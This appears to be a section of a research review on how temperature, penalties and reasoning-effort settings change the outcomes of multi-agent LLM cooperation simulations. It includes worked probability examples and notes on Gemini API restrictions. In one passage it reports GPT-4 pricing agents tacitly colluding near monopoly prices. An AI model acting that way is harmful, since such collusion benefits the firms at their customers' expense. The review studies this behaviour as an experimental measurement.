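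The simulated user's temperature also mattered. With the GPT-4o-mini assistant fixed at T = 0, lowering the user's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced unreliability from 51.0 to 30.5. Setting one agent to temperature 0 does little to stabilise a simulation in which the others still sample, because even a deterministic agent will behave differently from run to run if its partner sends it different messages.

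Unreliability stayed near 30 when both temperatures were 0. Laban and colleagues point out that models do not always return the same output at temperature 0 in practice, and that one changed token early in a conversation can alter everything after it. If each message had a 1 in 20 chance of changing when a conversation was repeated, a ten-message conversation would have a 60% chance of repeating exactly, and a 200-message conversation about a 0.004% chance. Some divergence of this kind should therefore be close to certain in a long simulation.

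These conversations were short because they ended when the assistant answered correctly or the user ran out of details to give. The simulated user also followed a script, while agents in a simulation can lead each other off topic. Laban and colleagues measured correct answers and did not look for loops, so their experiment is better evidence about whether low temperature makes separate runs give the same result than about whether it makes agents repeat themselves within a run.

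Changing the prompts also raised average scores more than one might expect from the temperature results. When the user restated all the details in one final message, GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 50.4 to 66.5 and GPT-4o's from 59.1 to 76.6. Gains in average score aren't directly comparable with changes in unreliability, but these gains suggest that the content of the history deserves at least as much attention as the temperature.

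### A simulated social movement at two temperatures

Temperature can also change the result of a simulation whose text remains readable. In *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*, Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) simulated Twitter reactions to events in three movements: #MeToo, the overturning of Roe v. Wade and Black Lives Matter. For each event, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the posts of 300 influential or active users. The simulation also included 700 ordinary users who wrote nothing and had only an attitude between −1 and 1, which a formula updated when they encountered other users' views.

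The team tried five such formulas. In the bounded confidence model, for example, a user moves towards another's view only if their views are already close. In the social judgement model, users also move away from views that are too distant from their own. Each simulation lasted 14 steps, and the team compared the average attitude over time with the attitudes real users had expressed.

The language-model agents ran at T = 0 and T = 1. The table gives the correlation between the simulated and real average attitudes, where 1 would be a perfect match in the pattern of rises and falls.

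| Formula for ordinary users | #MeToo, T = 0 | #MeToo, T = 1 | Roe, T = 0 | Roe, T = 1 | Black Lives Matter, T = 0 | Black Lives Matter, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Bounded confidence, several sources | 0.65 | 0.31 | −0.08 | −0.50 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Relative agreement | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Social judgement | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
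| Lorenz | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Mou and colleagues conclude that temperature can make "a huge difference" to the overall results. For #MeToo, raising the temperature weakened the match under every formula. For Roe, it weakened the match under two formulas and improved it under three. For Black Lives Matter, most of the changes were negligible. The choice of formula often mattered more than the temperature. For example, at T = 0, the correlations for Roe ranged from −0.08 to 0.76 across formulas.

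The spread of attitudes responded differently. At T = 1, the simulated spread was further from the real one under all five formulas for #MeToo, but closer under all five for Roe and under four of the five for Black Lives Matter. For Roe under the simplest formula, the higher temperature made the spread more realistic and the trend less realistic, so choosing a temperature to improve one measure could make the other worse.

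The five formulas are not independent tests. According to the paper's appendix, the team generated the language-model posts once to save money and reused them in ten runs of the rest of the simulation, although the caption of the main results table refers to three runs. If the temperature comparison worked the same way, each column of the table depends on a single sample of posts. Another sample at T = 1 might have given different correlations, and reusing the posts would hide that variation. The results show that the outcome can differ between two temperatures, but they do not separate the effect of temperature from chance variation in the posts.

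Fourteen steps are also too few to show whether a simulation would eventually loop or fragment. Some agents did become repetitive, retweeting themselves for several steps in a row. Mou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of incoming messages. The problem was worst for agents who followed nobody else in the simulated network, so they had little except their own posts to react to.

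## How decoding settings change measured cooperation

Cooperation studies usually summarize a run with one measure, such as the share of cooperative moves or whether a shared resource survived. Because decoding produces each move, temperature can change this measure. The size of the change depends largely on how a single defection affects the rest of the game.

### From one move to a cooperation rate

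Suppose two agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and each cooperates with probability 0.9 at T = 1 as long as nobody has defected. Neither agent forgives, so the first defection ends cooperation for good. Cooperation survives R rounds only if the agents make 2R cooperative choices in a row. If p is the probability of each choice, this happens with probability

p^(2R)

At T = 1, each choice has a 0.9 probability of being cooperative, so the chance that cooperation lasts 12 rounds (24 choices) is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. At T = 0.5, the odds of cooperating on each choice rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and the chance that cooperation lasts 12 rounds rises to 74%. Under greedy decoding, cooperation never ends.

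The last two columns below give the average number of rounds, out of 100, in which both agents cooperate. The first of these assumes the agents are unforgiving, and the second assumes they ignore past defections and keep cooperating with the same probability.

| T | Chance that an agent cooperates | Cooperation survives 12 rounds | Cooperation survives 100 rounds | Mutual cooperation, unforgiving agents | Mutual cooperation, agents who ignore defections |
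|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100 rounds | 100 rounds |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 74% | 9% | 37 rounds | 98 rounds |
| 0.7 | 0.958 | 36% | 0.02% | 11 rounds | 92 rounds |
| 1 | 0.900 | 8% | under 0.001% | 4 rounds | 81 rounds |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 reduces cooperation by 2 rounds for the forgiving pair and by 63 rounds for the unforgiving pair, even though the model's initial inclination to cooperate is identical in both cases. The conclusion also depends on how many rounds are run. At T = 0.5, cooperation usually lasts through 12 rounds but usually fails within 100.

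Lowering the temperature strengthens whichever choice is already more likely, so it can increase or reduce cooperation. An agent that cooperates with probability 0.4 at T = 1 does so with probability 0.31 at T = 0.5 and never under greedy decoding. An average over several models could therefore show no effect of temperature even if some models became more cooperative and others less.

### When the model reasons first

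The calculation assumes that the agent chooses its move without reasoning first. If it does reason first, temperature affects the reasoning, and the result can be the opposite.

Suppose an agent's reply can open in four ways. One opening, with probability 0.4, is about the agent's own payoff and always leads to defection. The other three, with probability 0.2 each, are about fairness, the partner and the long run, and always lead to cooperation. At T = 1 the agent cooperates 60% of the time, the same rate as an agent that writes "cooperate" with probability 0.6 without reasoning first.

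| T | Cooperation, move written directly | Cooperation, move follows reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 55% | 68% |

Greedy decoding picks the most probable opening, which is selfish, even though cooperative openings are more probable in total. A cooperation rate measured at one temperature therefore does not show whether changing the temperature would raise or lower cooperation.

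The required answer format determines which column is more accurate. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) asked models to give the action before the reason, so the reason could not influence the move. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), agents reasoned before giving their final answer.

### Unreadable replies that become moves

Temperature can also change the measured cooperation rate without changing any agent's decision. At high temperatures, more replies are unreadable to the simulation software. If the software assigns a fallback action to those replies, it records that action as if the agent had chosen it.

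Let c be the cooperation rate among readable replies and u the share of replies that are unreadable. The measured rate is

(1 − u)c + uf

where f is 1 if the fallback action is to cooperate and 0 if it is to defect. Suppose agents cooperate in 60% of readable replies at every temperature, but a higher temperature makes 20% of replies unreadable. The measured rate then rises to 68% with a cooperative fallback or falls to 48% with a defecting one.

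Far fewer errors are enough to end cooperation when agents never forgive a defection. If two such agents would otherwise always cooperate, but the software records the 1% of replies it cannot read as defections, cooperation has a 79% chance of lasting 12 rounds and a 13% chance of lasting 100.

Asking the model again after an unreadable reply reduces the need for fallback actions. In Huynh and colleagues' game, if a reply lacked the labelled final line for the move, the software took the last allowed amount mentioned in the reply. If there was none, it repeated the request up to three times, each with a fresh random seed. It also repeated the request when a reply was cut off at the length limit, raising the limit to as much as four times the original, because a number in unfinished reasoning may not be the agent's decision. Across 187,000 decisions, no reply remained unreadable and only two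 lacked the labelled line. Fallback actions therefore cannot explain the study's results, which came from runs at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

Retrying unreadable replies can bias the measured cooperation rate if some decisions are harder to read than others. Suppose cooperative replies are longer, so that 40% of them are unreadable, compared with 10% of defecting ones. An agent that intends to cooperate 60% of the time then produces usable cooperative replies on 36% of attempts and usable defecting replies on another 36%. Retrying until a reply is usable gives a measured cooperation rate of 50%. The final data would not show this problem, because retries remove nearly all unreadable replies. If 20% of replies were unreadable and each attempt were independent, three retries would leave only 0.16% unreadable. Counting the first attempts that failed at each temperature would reveal the problem.

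### Penalties on the names of the moves

Repetition penalties are commonly used to stop loops, but a player in a repeated game has to keep using the same few words. Two kinds of penalty affect those words differently.

The usual repetition penalty lowers the score of any token that has already appeared, regardless of how many times. It divides a positive score by a number such as 1.2 and multiplies a negative score by the same number. A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each time the token has appeared. Some programs count tokens in the prompt and others count only those in the reply, which matters a great deal when the prompt contains the history of the game.

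The prompt that Fontana and colleagues used illustrates how unevenly the two action names can appear, although they report no penalty. The rules contain "Cooperate" and "Defect" five times each. The prompt then lists both players' moves in the last ten rounds and gives each player's totals, which include each word twice more. If both players have cooperated for ten rounds, "Cooperate" appears 27 times and "Defect" 7 times.

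Suppose "Cooperate" and "Defect" are each a single token, with scores of 12 and 9.8 respectively. The agent then cooperates with probability 0.9 at T = 1.

| Penalty and the text it counts | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Repetition penalty of 1.2, prompt included | 86% |
| Frequency penalty of 0.1, prompt included | 55% |
| Frequency penalty of 0.2, prompt included | 14% |
| Either penalty, reply only, action written first | 90% |

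The frequency penalty makes defection more likely the longer the players have cooperated. The effect stops growing after ten rounds because the prompt shows only ten; if it showed the full history, the effect would keep growing every round. An experimenter could easily mistake the rise in defection for agents growing tired of cooperating or becoming tempted to exploit a trusting partner.

The repetition penalty has less effect here because both words appear in the rules. Dividing both scores by 1.2 has the same effect on the choice between them as raising the temperature to 1.2. The penalty also lowers both scores relative to those of words that have not yet appeared, which makes an unreadable answer more likely.

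Presence-based penalties have a larger effect when only one of the moves has appeared. For example, an agent might argue for cooperating and write "Cooperate" in its reasoning before it names its move. If the penalty counts only the reply, it lowers that word's score from 12 to 10 and leaves "Defect" at 9.8, so the chance of cooperating falls to 55%. This may not happen if the word appears in the middle of a sentence, because "cooperate" there is often a different token from "Cooperate" at the start of an answer.

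### Experiments in which temperature changed little

Huynh and colleagues ran most of their ten-round contribution game at T = 0.7 and repeated part of it at T = 0, with 20 games per model. An equal share of the target was 20 units per player over the ten rounds. Lowering the temperature to 0 changed each of the five models' average contribution by at most 0.3 units. Rerunning the original prompt at 0.7 changed it by up to 0.5 units, so the temperature effect was no larger than the variation between repetitions.

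For at least one model, we would expect this from the temperature rule. In the main experiment, 99.7% of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players contributed exactly 2 in all ten rounds at T = 0.7. That choice was already nearly certain, so greedy decoding could hardly change it.

A higher temperature might still change the result. If those players wrote their moves directly and had only one realistic alternative to 2, about 97% of them would still play the equal split throughout at T = 1. In a group of six, at least one player would depart from it in roughly one game in five. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows why we can infer little about temperatures of 1 or 1.2 from comparing 0 with 0.7.

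The average contribution can also hide changes in how often groups succeed. Qwen3-235B players averaged 18.4 units, close to the 20 they needed, but they usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and their groups reached the target in only 2% of games in the main experiment. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 19.9 at T = 0.7 and 20.0 at T = 0. Near an exact threshold, even that small difference could determine whether a group succeeds.

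Fontana and colleagues ran longer games of 100 rounds. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted opponents, each of which cooperated with a fixed probability between 0 and 1. The main experiment used a temperature of 0.7, with 100 games per opponent. The team also ran 10 games per opponent at a temperature of 0.1 and 10 at a temperature of 1. For each model, they compared the curves relating its cooperation rate to its opponent's at different temperatures. The correlations between these curves ranged from 0.97 to 1.

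These correlations show that the curves had similar shapes, not that the cooperation rates were equal. If a higher temperature had raised cooperation by 20 percentage points against every opponent, the correlation would still be 1. A high correlation is especially easy to obtain for Llama 3 because, at T = 0.7, it cooperated less than 30% of the time against every opponent except the one that always cooperated, with which it cooperated nearly 100% of the time. If Llama 3 also cooperated much more with that opponent at the other temperatures, that one data point is enough to produce a high correlation.

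The curve for GPT-3.5 did change with temperature. At the higher temperatures, its cooperation rose steadily with the opponent's, while at low temperature it switched more abruptly from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating. The temperature rule would produce this pattern, because lowering the temperature pushes the probability of each choice towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. A choice with a probability of 30% at T = 0.7 would fall to about 0.3% at T = 0.1, and one with a probability of 70% would rise to about 99.7%. A researcher looking for the level of trust at which GPT-3.5 starts to cooperate would therefore find a sharp threshold at low temperature and a gradual slope at higher ones.

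The experiment is also limited because the opponents acted at random whatever the model did, so a stray defection could not provoke retaliation. This is the forgiving case from the first table, where even large differences in temperature have modest effects. The team found no usable temperatures above 1, because the models' output turned into seemingly random tokens.

*Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) also reports that agents cooperated consistently across temperatures in a number-guessing game. Twenty-four GPT-4 agents each chose a number from 0 to 100, and those closest to two-thirds of the average won. Every winner received the full prize, so the group did best if everyone chose the same number. The agents could talk for up to three rounds before choosing, and the researchers treated a fall in the variance of the chosen numbers as a sign of cooperation.

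Discussion may explain this, because once several agents have agreed on a number, it appears repeatedly in every agent's prompt and becomes a very likely answer. Each agent also chooses only once, so a stray choice can't affect later rounds.

### Experiments in which it may have decided the outcome

Borah adapted "bosses and kings", a laboratory experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people, into a repeated game for four agents. As in GovSim, whatever is left in the shared pool doubles after each round up to a limit, which is $120 here. The pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In the equal version, every agent can take up to $30 a round. In the "king" version, three peasants choose first, and then the king sees what they took and can take any amount of the rest.

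The main experiment used T = 0. Borah then ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at three higher temperatures, with five runs of up to 12 rounds at each setting. A run survives if the pool lasts all 12 rounds.

| Model and version | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.6 | T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, equal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, king | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini, equal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
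| GPT-4o-mini, king | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fall from 100% to 80% reflects one failed run out of five. Across the four temperatures, 18 of GPT-4o's 20 runs with a king survived. If temperature had no effect and the two failures fell at random, both would occur in the ten runs at the higher temperatures about 24% of the time. The result could therefore reflect a real effect or chance.

The five runs at T = 0.6 lasted 10.8 rounds on average, so the one that failed must have lasted 6. At T = 0.9 the average was 10.4, so the failed run lasted 4. In both failed runs, the king and peasants kept the pool going for several rounds before it collapsed. At every temperature, the king took on average between 28% and 36% of what the peasants left. Borah concludes that higher temperatures made GPT-4o less reliable without consistently making it greedier.

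The rules make the king version more sensitive to a single unusual choice. In one GPT-4o run, the peasants took $12 each and the king usually took $15, which left $69 to double. If the king takes $75 just once, only $9 remains and the pool collapses immediately. In the equal version, no agent can take more than $30. If three agents take $12 and the fourth takes $30, the remaining $54 doubles to $108, only $12 less than the pool held before.

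Even in a game where the pool is easily exhausted, temperature may have little effect on how long runs last. As king, GPT-4o-mini took 87% to 96% of the remaining pool on average, and no run lasted longer than a few rounds at any temperature. The model was already almost certain to take too much, and randomness did not produce smaller harvests often enough to save the pool.

The clearest change with temperature appeared in Wu and colleagues' pricing game. Two GPT-4 agents each ran a firm selling the same product and set its price every round. Competition would drive the price to 6, while firms acting together as a monopolist would charge 8. When the agents could not communicate, they usually settled near 7 after about 400 rounds. The researchers call this tacit collusion, which benefits the firms at their customers' expense.

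The researchers compared temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.2 in simulations where the firms could not communicate. At 0 and 0.7 the firms colluded, although their prices followed different patterns before they did. At 1.2 their prices did not stay between 6 and 8, and the researchers describe the agents' behaviour as less reasonable.

This could mean that the agents stopped colluding, or only that they sometimes wrote stray prices. To count as colluding, the firms had to keep their prices close together and within the range for 200 rounds. If each round had a 1% chance of a stray price, the firms would get through 200 rounds without one only 13% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, they would do so 82% of the time.

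Stray prices are plausible at that setting. The team's standard configuration set top-p to 1, which removes no tokens, and a wrong first digit can turn a price of 7 into 17. The agents also saw every price from the previous 20 rounds, so an accidental price could prompt a response many rounds later. Checking how often prices left the range and whether they returned the next round would help distinguish isolated errors from a price war.

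### Temperature compared with the prompt

Huynh and colleagues tested prompt changes in the same game, so their results are directly comparable. The table gives the average contribution per player, pooled across games with a low and a high risk of losing everything.

| Condition | Grok 4.20 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, T = 0.7 | 35.1 | 18.4 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 20.9 |
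| Original prompt, T = 0 | 35.1 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| First rewording | 31.8 | 19.4 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| Second rewording | 20.6 | 18.0 | 19.8 | 20.0 | 20.9 |
| Hints about an equal split removed | 40.0 | 34.7 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 21.7 |
| Neutral wording and a selfish goal | 37.7 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 20.1 | 20.0 |

The two rewordings kept every rule and hint, so they are the fairest comparison with a change of temperature. Four of the five models barely responded to either. The second rewording cut the contribution of the fifth, Grok 4.20, by 14.5 units, but its average was the same at both temperatures.

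Removing the hints strongly affected two models. The hints in the original prompt were that the target came to an average of 2 per player per round and that contributing 2 every round would leave a player with 20. Without them, Qwen3-235B nearly doubled its contribution and began to reach the target, but contributed far more than needed.

The last row changes the agent's goal by telling it that only its own cash payoff matters, so a large effect is less surprising. The effect was largest when there was no risk, with Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution falling from 20.9 to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 20.0 to 1.4. With neutral wording and no stated goal, the averages were 18.0 and 19.9.

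The amount of history in the prompt can matter just as much. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 play against an opponent that always defected. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, Llama 2 soon started defecting and continued to. When it showed the whole game, Llama 2 also started defecting, but it gradually went back to cooperating, and it cooperated fully after round 50. A 20-round experiment would not have shown most of this reversal. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 behaved much the same with either history, so the effect depends on the model. The team left Llama 2 out of the temperature comparison because they had lost access to it through the service they used.

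In Wu and colleagues' number-guessing game, instructing agents in the prompt that they must cooperate reduced the variance of their choices to zero after one round of discussion. Telling them that they did not like to cooperate made their choices much more varied in every condition.

Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels to check whether the models were acting out a familiar story about greedy monarchs. GPT-4o still sustained the pool in all five runs, and GPT-4o-mini still destroyed it in all five.

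Prompts had larger effects than temperature in these experiments, but the comparison is uneven. Huynh and colleagues tested five alternative prompts but only one alternative temperature, and they chose some of the prompts because they expected them to matter. Of the experiments here, only the pricing game has reported results for temperatures well above T = 1, and temperature did change the outcome there. That experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about the temperature at which newer models would start to fail.

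### What short experiments can miss

A result is most likely to hold across temperatures when the models are nearly certain of their moves and the group can tolerate a few mistakes. GPT-4o with a king had less room for error, as do groups that aim for an exact target. When Huynh and colleagues put one Qwen3-235B player in a group with five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players, the group reached its target in only 11 of 30 games, because the Qwen player usually contributed nothing in the last round. Groups of only Gemini players always reached the target. A single zero contribution produced by chance during sampling could also make a group miss its target, unless another player made up the difference.

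Longer runs give such accidents more chances to happen. Suppose that at a certain temperature, a king has a 2% chance each round of taking so much that the pool collapses. The pool would then survive 12 rounds 78% of the time, so five runs of that length would typically include one failure. It would survive 100 rounds 13% of the time and 300 rounds about 0.2% of the time. If the higher temperatures did cause the two failures in Borah's experiment, the same settings could determine the outcome of a longer simulation.

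This projection assumes a constant risk, which may be wrong in either direction. Agents that have cooperated for 50 rounds have a long cooperative history in their prompts, which could make a stray move less likely. But if one occurs, a long history can prolong the retaliation, as it did in Liu and colleagues' games.

None of these four studies settles the matter. Borah's runs lasted at most 12 rounds, and those of Huynh and colleagues lasted ten. The games of Fontana and colleagues lasted 100 rounds, but the opponents could not respond. In Wu and colleagues' pricing game, agents responded to each other and could play up to 1,200 rounds, but the text does not give the number of rounds or runs at each temperature. A stronger test would run the same responsive agents for several hundred rounds at each temperature, with enough repetitions to distinguish a 2% risk of collapse per round from no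 risk. Ten runs of 100 rounds at each temperature would usually be enough, because about nine of the ten runs with a 2% risk would collapse.

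## Models whose temperature cannot be set or does not fix the output

Experimenters can compare temperatures only on a model that applies the value they request, and several of Google's recent models do not. Even a model that does can produce different text when run twice at temperature 0.

### From advice to restriction

Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature of all Gemini 3 models at 1.0, because Google optimised their reasoning for that value. It warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. The guide gives no loop rates, but the warning is consistent with what Pipis and colleagues measured in open reasoning models.

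On July 21, 2026, Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k and released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Both models accept requests that contain these settings, but Google ignores the values. But a custom frequency or presence penalty causes an error, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives the same rules for that model.

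The table also lists each model's default thinking level, which limits how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Release in 2026 | What happens to a custom temperature | Default thinking level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | February 19 | Google advises against setting one | high |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 21 | ignored | minimal |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 21 | ignored | medium |
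| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | ignored | medium |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | ignored | medium |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | Google tells developers to remove it | medium |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | Google tells developers to remove it | medium |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November 12 | Google tells developers to remove it | high |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18 | Google tells developers to remove it | high |

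In its July notice, Google announced that future model generations would return an error for all three sampling settings. It is less clear whether Gemini 4 does. In its migration guide, Google Cloud tells developers to remove temperature, top-p, top-k and both penalties from requests to Gemini 4. It says that an outdated setting for the amount of reasoning returns an error, but does not say the same of temperature. Experimenters should therefore test whether setting temperature returns an error before relying on one to warn them.

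Reusing older example code can easily lead to mistakes. A sample request for Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature to 0, both penalties to 0.0 and the number of candidate answers to 1. If a researcher copied it and changed the model to Gemini 3.7 Flash, the penalties and the candidate setting would cause errors. Deleting those three lines would remove the errors but leave the temperature of 0, which would have no effect.

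Google also no longer lets developers write the opening words of a model's reply. Experimenters could previously use those words to make moves easier to read, for example by starting the reply with "I will catch" so that a number was very likely to come next. Google recommends instead giving the model format instructions or a schema that restricts the form of the answer.

Some models reject only certain combinations of settings. In a bug report for the website software Drupal, *Claude newer models throw error when using `temperature` and `top_p`*, lbesenyei writes that newer Claude models return an error when a request contains both temperature and top-p, and mentions Sonnet 4.6. This is a user's report, not a statement by Anthropic. Perez and colleagues ran their text-retelling chains with a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. If the report is right, an experimenter repeating those chains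 on such a model would have to drop one of the two settings.

Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines choose the decoding software, so they can still set the temperature and the truncation rule and decide which applies first.

### Sweeps that never took place

An ignored temperature setting is harder to notice than a rejected one, because a rejected setting stops the experiment, while an ignored one lets it finish and produce a complete table of results. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the setting, so a team that requests temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.2 will run the same condition three times. The results will probably look similar, and the team may conclude that cooperation is robust to temperature.

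The requested temperature probably had no effect in part of the experiment by Huynh and colleagues. Their Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players contributed 20.0 units on average at requested temperatures of both 0.7 and 0. Google's restriction on setting temperature has applied to this model since its release, so the two conditions were probably repetitions of each other, and we can't infer anything about the effect of temperature from their matching averages.

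The restriction also changes how to read the finding that 99.7% of these players contributed exactly 2 in every round. If the model ran at 1.0, the default Google Cloud lists for Gemini 3.6 Flash, then it was already this consistent at T = 1, and it would be a mistake to treat the result as coming from 0.7 and predict more stray contributions at 1. But the listed default may not show how the model sampled, because Google Cloud also describes Gemini 3 models as managing their own sampling.

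An ignored temperature setting can also lead a team to report an effect that isn't real. Suppose a team compares two requested temperatures on ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The team has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference, even though nothing changed between the conditions.

In the sweep by Kong and colleagues, the temperature setting clearly took effect, because vocabulary differed more between the runs at T = 0 and T = 2 than it would between repetitions of a single condition. A small or missing effect is harder to interpret, because the model may be insensitive to temperature or the new value may never have reached it.

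Researchers can also lose control of temperature partway through a study. In a forum thread titled *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, a user wrote that both settings could still be changed through the API. Since October 8, 2026, Google's Gemini API has redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. If the user was right, a sweep that ran from September to late October would have switched models and lost its temperature setting with no error message.

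EvoLink, a vendor whose blog covers the change, argues that the present stage is the most dangerous because requests still succeed. Once Google returns errors instead, ordinary software tests will catch the problem.

### Checking whether the setting works

The simplest way to check whether the temperature setting works is to send the same prompt many times at two requested temperatures and compare how much the answers vary. The prompt needs to have several plausible short answers, as a request to name any animal does. Asking for a move from the simulation may be a poor choice, because an agent that contributes 2 almost every time will show little variation whether or not the setting works.

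Suppose the model answers with one of four animals, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% at T = 1, and each name is a single token. The table shows how these probabilities would change with temperature if the setting worked. The last column gives the chance that two answers match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities.

| Requested T | Share of the most common answer | Chance that two answers match |
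|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 46% | 34% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 33% | 26% |

With 50 calls at each setting, the most common answer should appear about 50 times at T = 0 and about 20 times at T = 1. If it appears about 20 times at both, the temperature setting has no effect. Comparing T = 0.7 with T = 1 is much less useful, because the expected counts are 23 and 20. Telling these two settings apart reliably would take roughly 1,000 calls at each.

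The researcher should alternate between the two settings, so that a change of model during the test affects both equally. The test should use the same software and account as the simulation, since any program between the researcher and the model could drop the setting. A clear difference shows that the setting has an effect, but not that the model uses the exact value requested. A service could, for example, treat every value above 1 as 1.

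### Why temperature 0 can still give different text

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the scores it depends on can vary slightly between identical requests. Computers round to a limited number of digits after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result.

For example, suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real systems keep more digits, but computing a single token's score involves very many additions.

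Batching can change this order. A commercial service usually processes requests from many customers together, and the software may split the additions differently depending on the number of requests in the batch. The last digits of an agent's scores can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

Small differences in token scores between runs rarely matter when one token is far ahead, but they can decide a near tie. Suppose "10" leads "12" by 0.001 in one run and trails it by 0.001 in another. Greedy decoding picks "10" in the first run and "12" in the second, so the agent acts differently. With sampling at T = 1, if one of the two is picked, the chance that it is "10" falls only from 50.025% in the first run to 49.975% in the second.

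Some services also accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Google Cloud's sample request for Gemini 3.5 Flash sets both a seed and a temperature of 0. A seed makes sampling more repeatable if the model's scores stay the same, but it cannot prevent the scores from changing. It has no effect under greedy decoding, which makes no random draws.

In 2025 tests by Laban and colleagues at temperature 0, unreliability was 6.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 for GPT-4o, even when the models received the whole task at once. Both figures would have been zero if every attempt had produced the same answer and the marking had been consistent. They probably understate the variation in wording, since two different texts can earn the same score.

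### How one different token separates two runs

In a simulation, the consequences of one different output can keep growing even if the agents' behaviour never changes again. Suppose five agents run the fishery twice at temperature 0, and each intends to take 10 tons every month. In month 3 of the second run, a near tie makes one agent write "12". The group catches 52 tons instead of 50, so 48 remain and double to 96. After that, all five take 10 tons every month, regardless of how many fish are left.

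| Month | Fish at the start, first run | Fish at the start, second run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 96 |
| 5 | 100 | 92 |
| 6 | 100 | 84 |
| 7 | 100 | 68 |
| 8 | 100 | 36 |

The shortfall doubles every month because the missing fish do not reproduce. In month 8 the agents try to take 50 tons from a lake that holds 36, and the fishery collapses. In the first run, the lake stays full indefinitely.

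Agents that respond to the stock can prevent this. If each takes a tenth of the fish instead of a fixed 10 tons, the second run stays at 96. Its prompts still differ from the first run's from then on, so later near ties can resolve differently and lead to different conversations.

A few matching runs at temperature 0 are therefore weak evidence that the outcome is certain. If a difference like this caused a collapse in one run out of ten, three runs would all finish without a collapse 73% of the time.

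### What reasoning effort changes

As companies have restricted temperature, they have offered settings for reasoning effort. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced thinking level, which controls the maximum depth of the model's thinking. Google's Gemini 3 guide describes the levels as relative allowances, not guaranteed numbers of tokens. Even the minimal level does not ensure that the model skips reasoning.

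Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* recommends low effort for tasks that need quick answers and high effort for mathematics and difficult tasks with many steps. A fishing agent at low effort might notice that everyone took 10 tons last month and do the same. At high effort, it might also calculate next month's stock and find that the group needs to catch less.

In its guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google Cloud suggests using thinking level and answer schemas to "control determinism", but neither has the same effect as temperature. Temperature changes the probabilities of possible next tokens without changing their ranking. Changing the thinking level changes the text the model writes before it decides, and that text can reverse the ranking. For example, if "10" has a probability of 0.7 after brief reasoning, "8" might have a probability of 0.7 after longer reasoning. The agent would then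 behave differently but be just as unpredictable.

More reasoning could make moves more consistent if most lines of argument lead to the same answer, or less consistent because a longer text has more points at which two attempts can diverge. An experiment that varies reasoning effort therefore cannot separate the effect of deliberation on cooperation from the effect of a change in randomness.

A schema limits the form of the answer. One that allows only "cooperate" and "defect" can prevent unreadable replies, but the agent can still choose between them at random, for example with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Google also suggests putting explicit rules in the instructions to make output more predictable. Such rules could make one move nearly certain, but in a cooperation study they may also dictate the behaviour that the experiment is supposed to measure.

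It is easy to change the effort level by accident because defaults differ between models. Switching from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to Gemini 3.8 Flash without specifying a level raises the effort from minimal to medium. Experimenters cannot always keep the level fixed, because Gemini 3.8 Flash does not support minimal effort.

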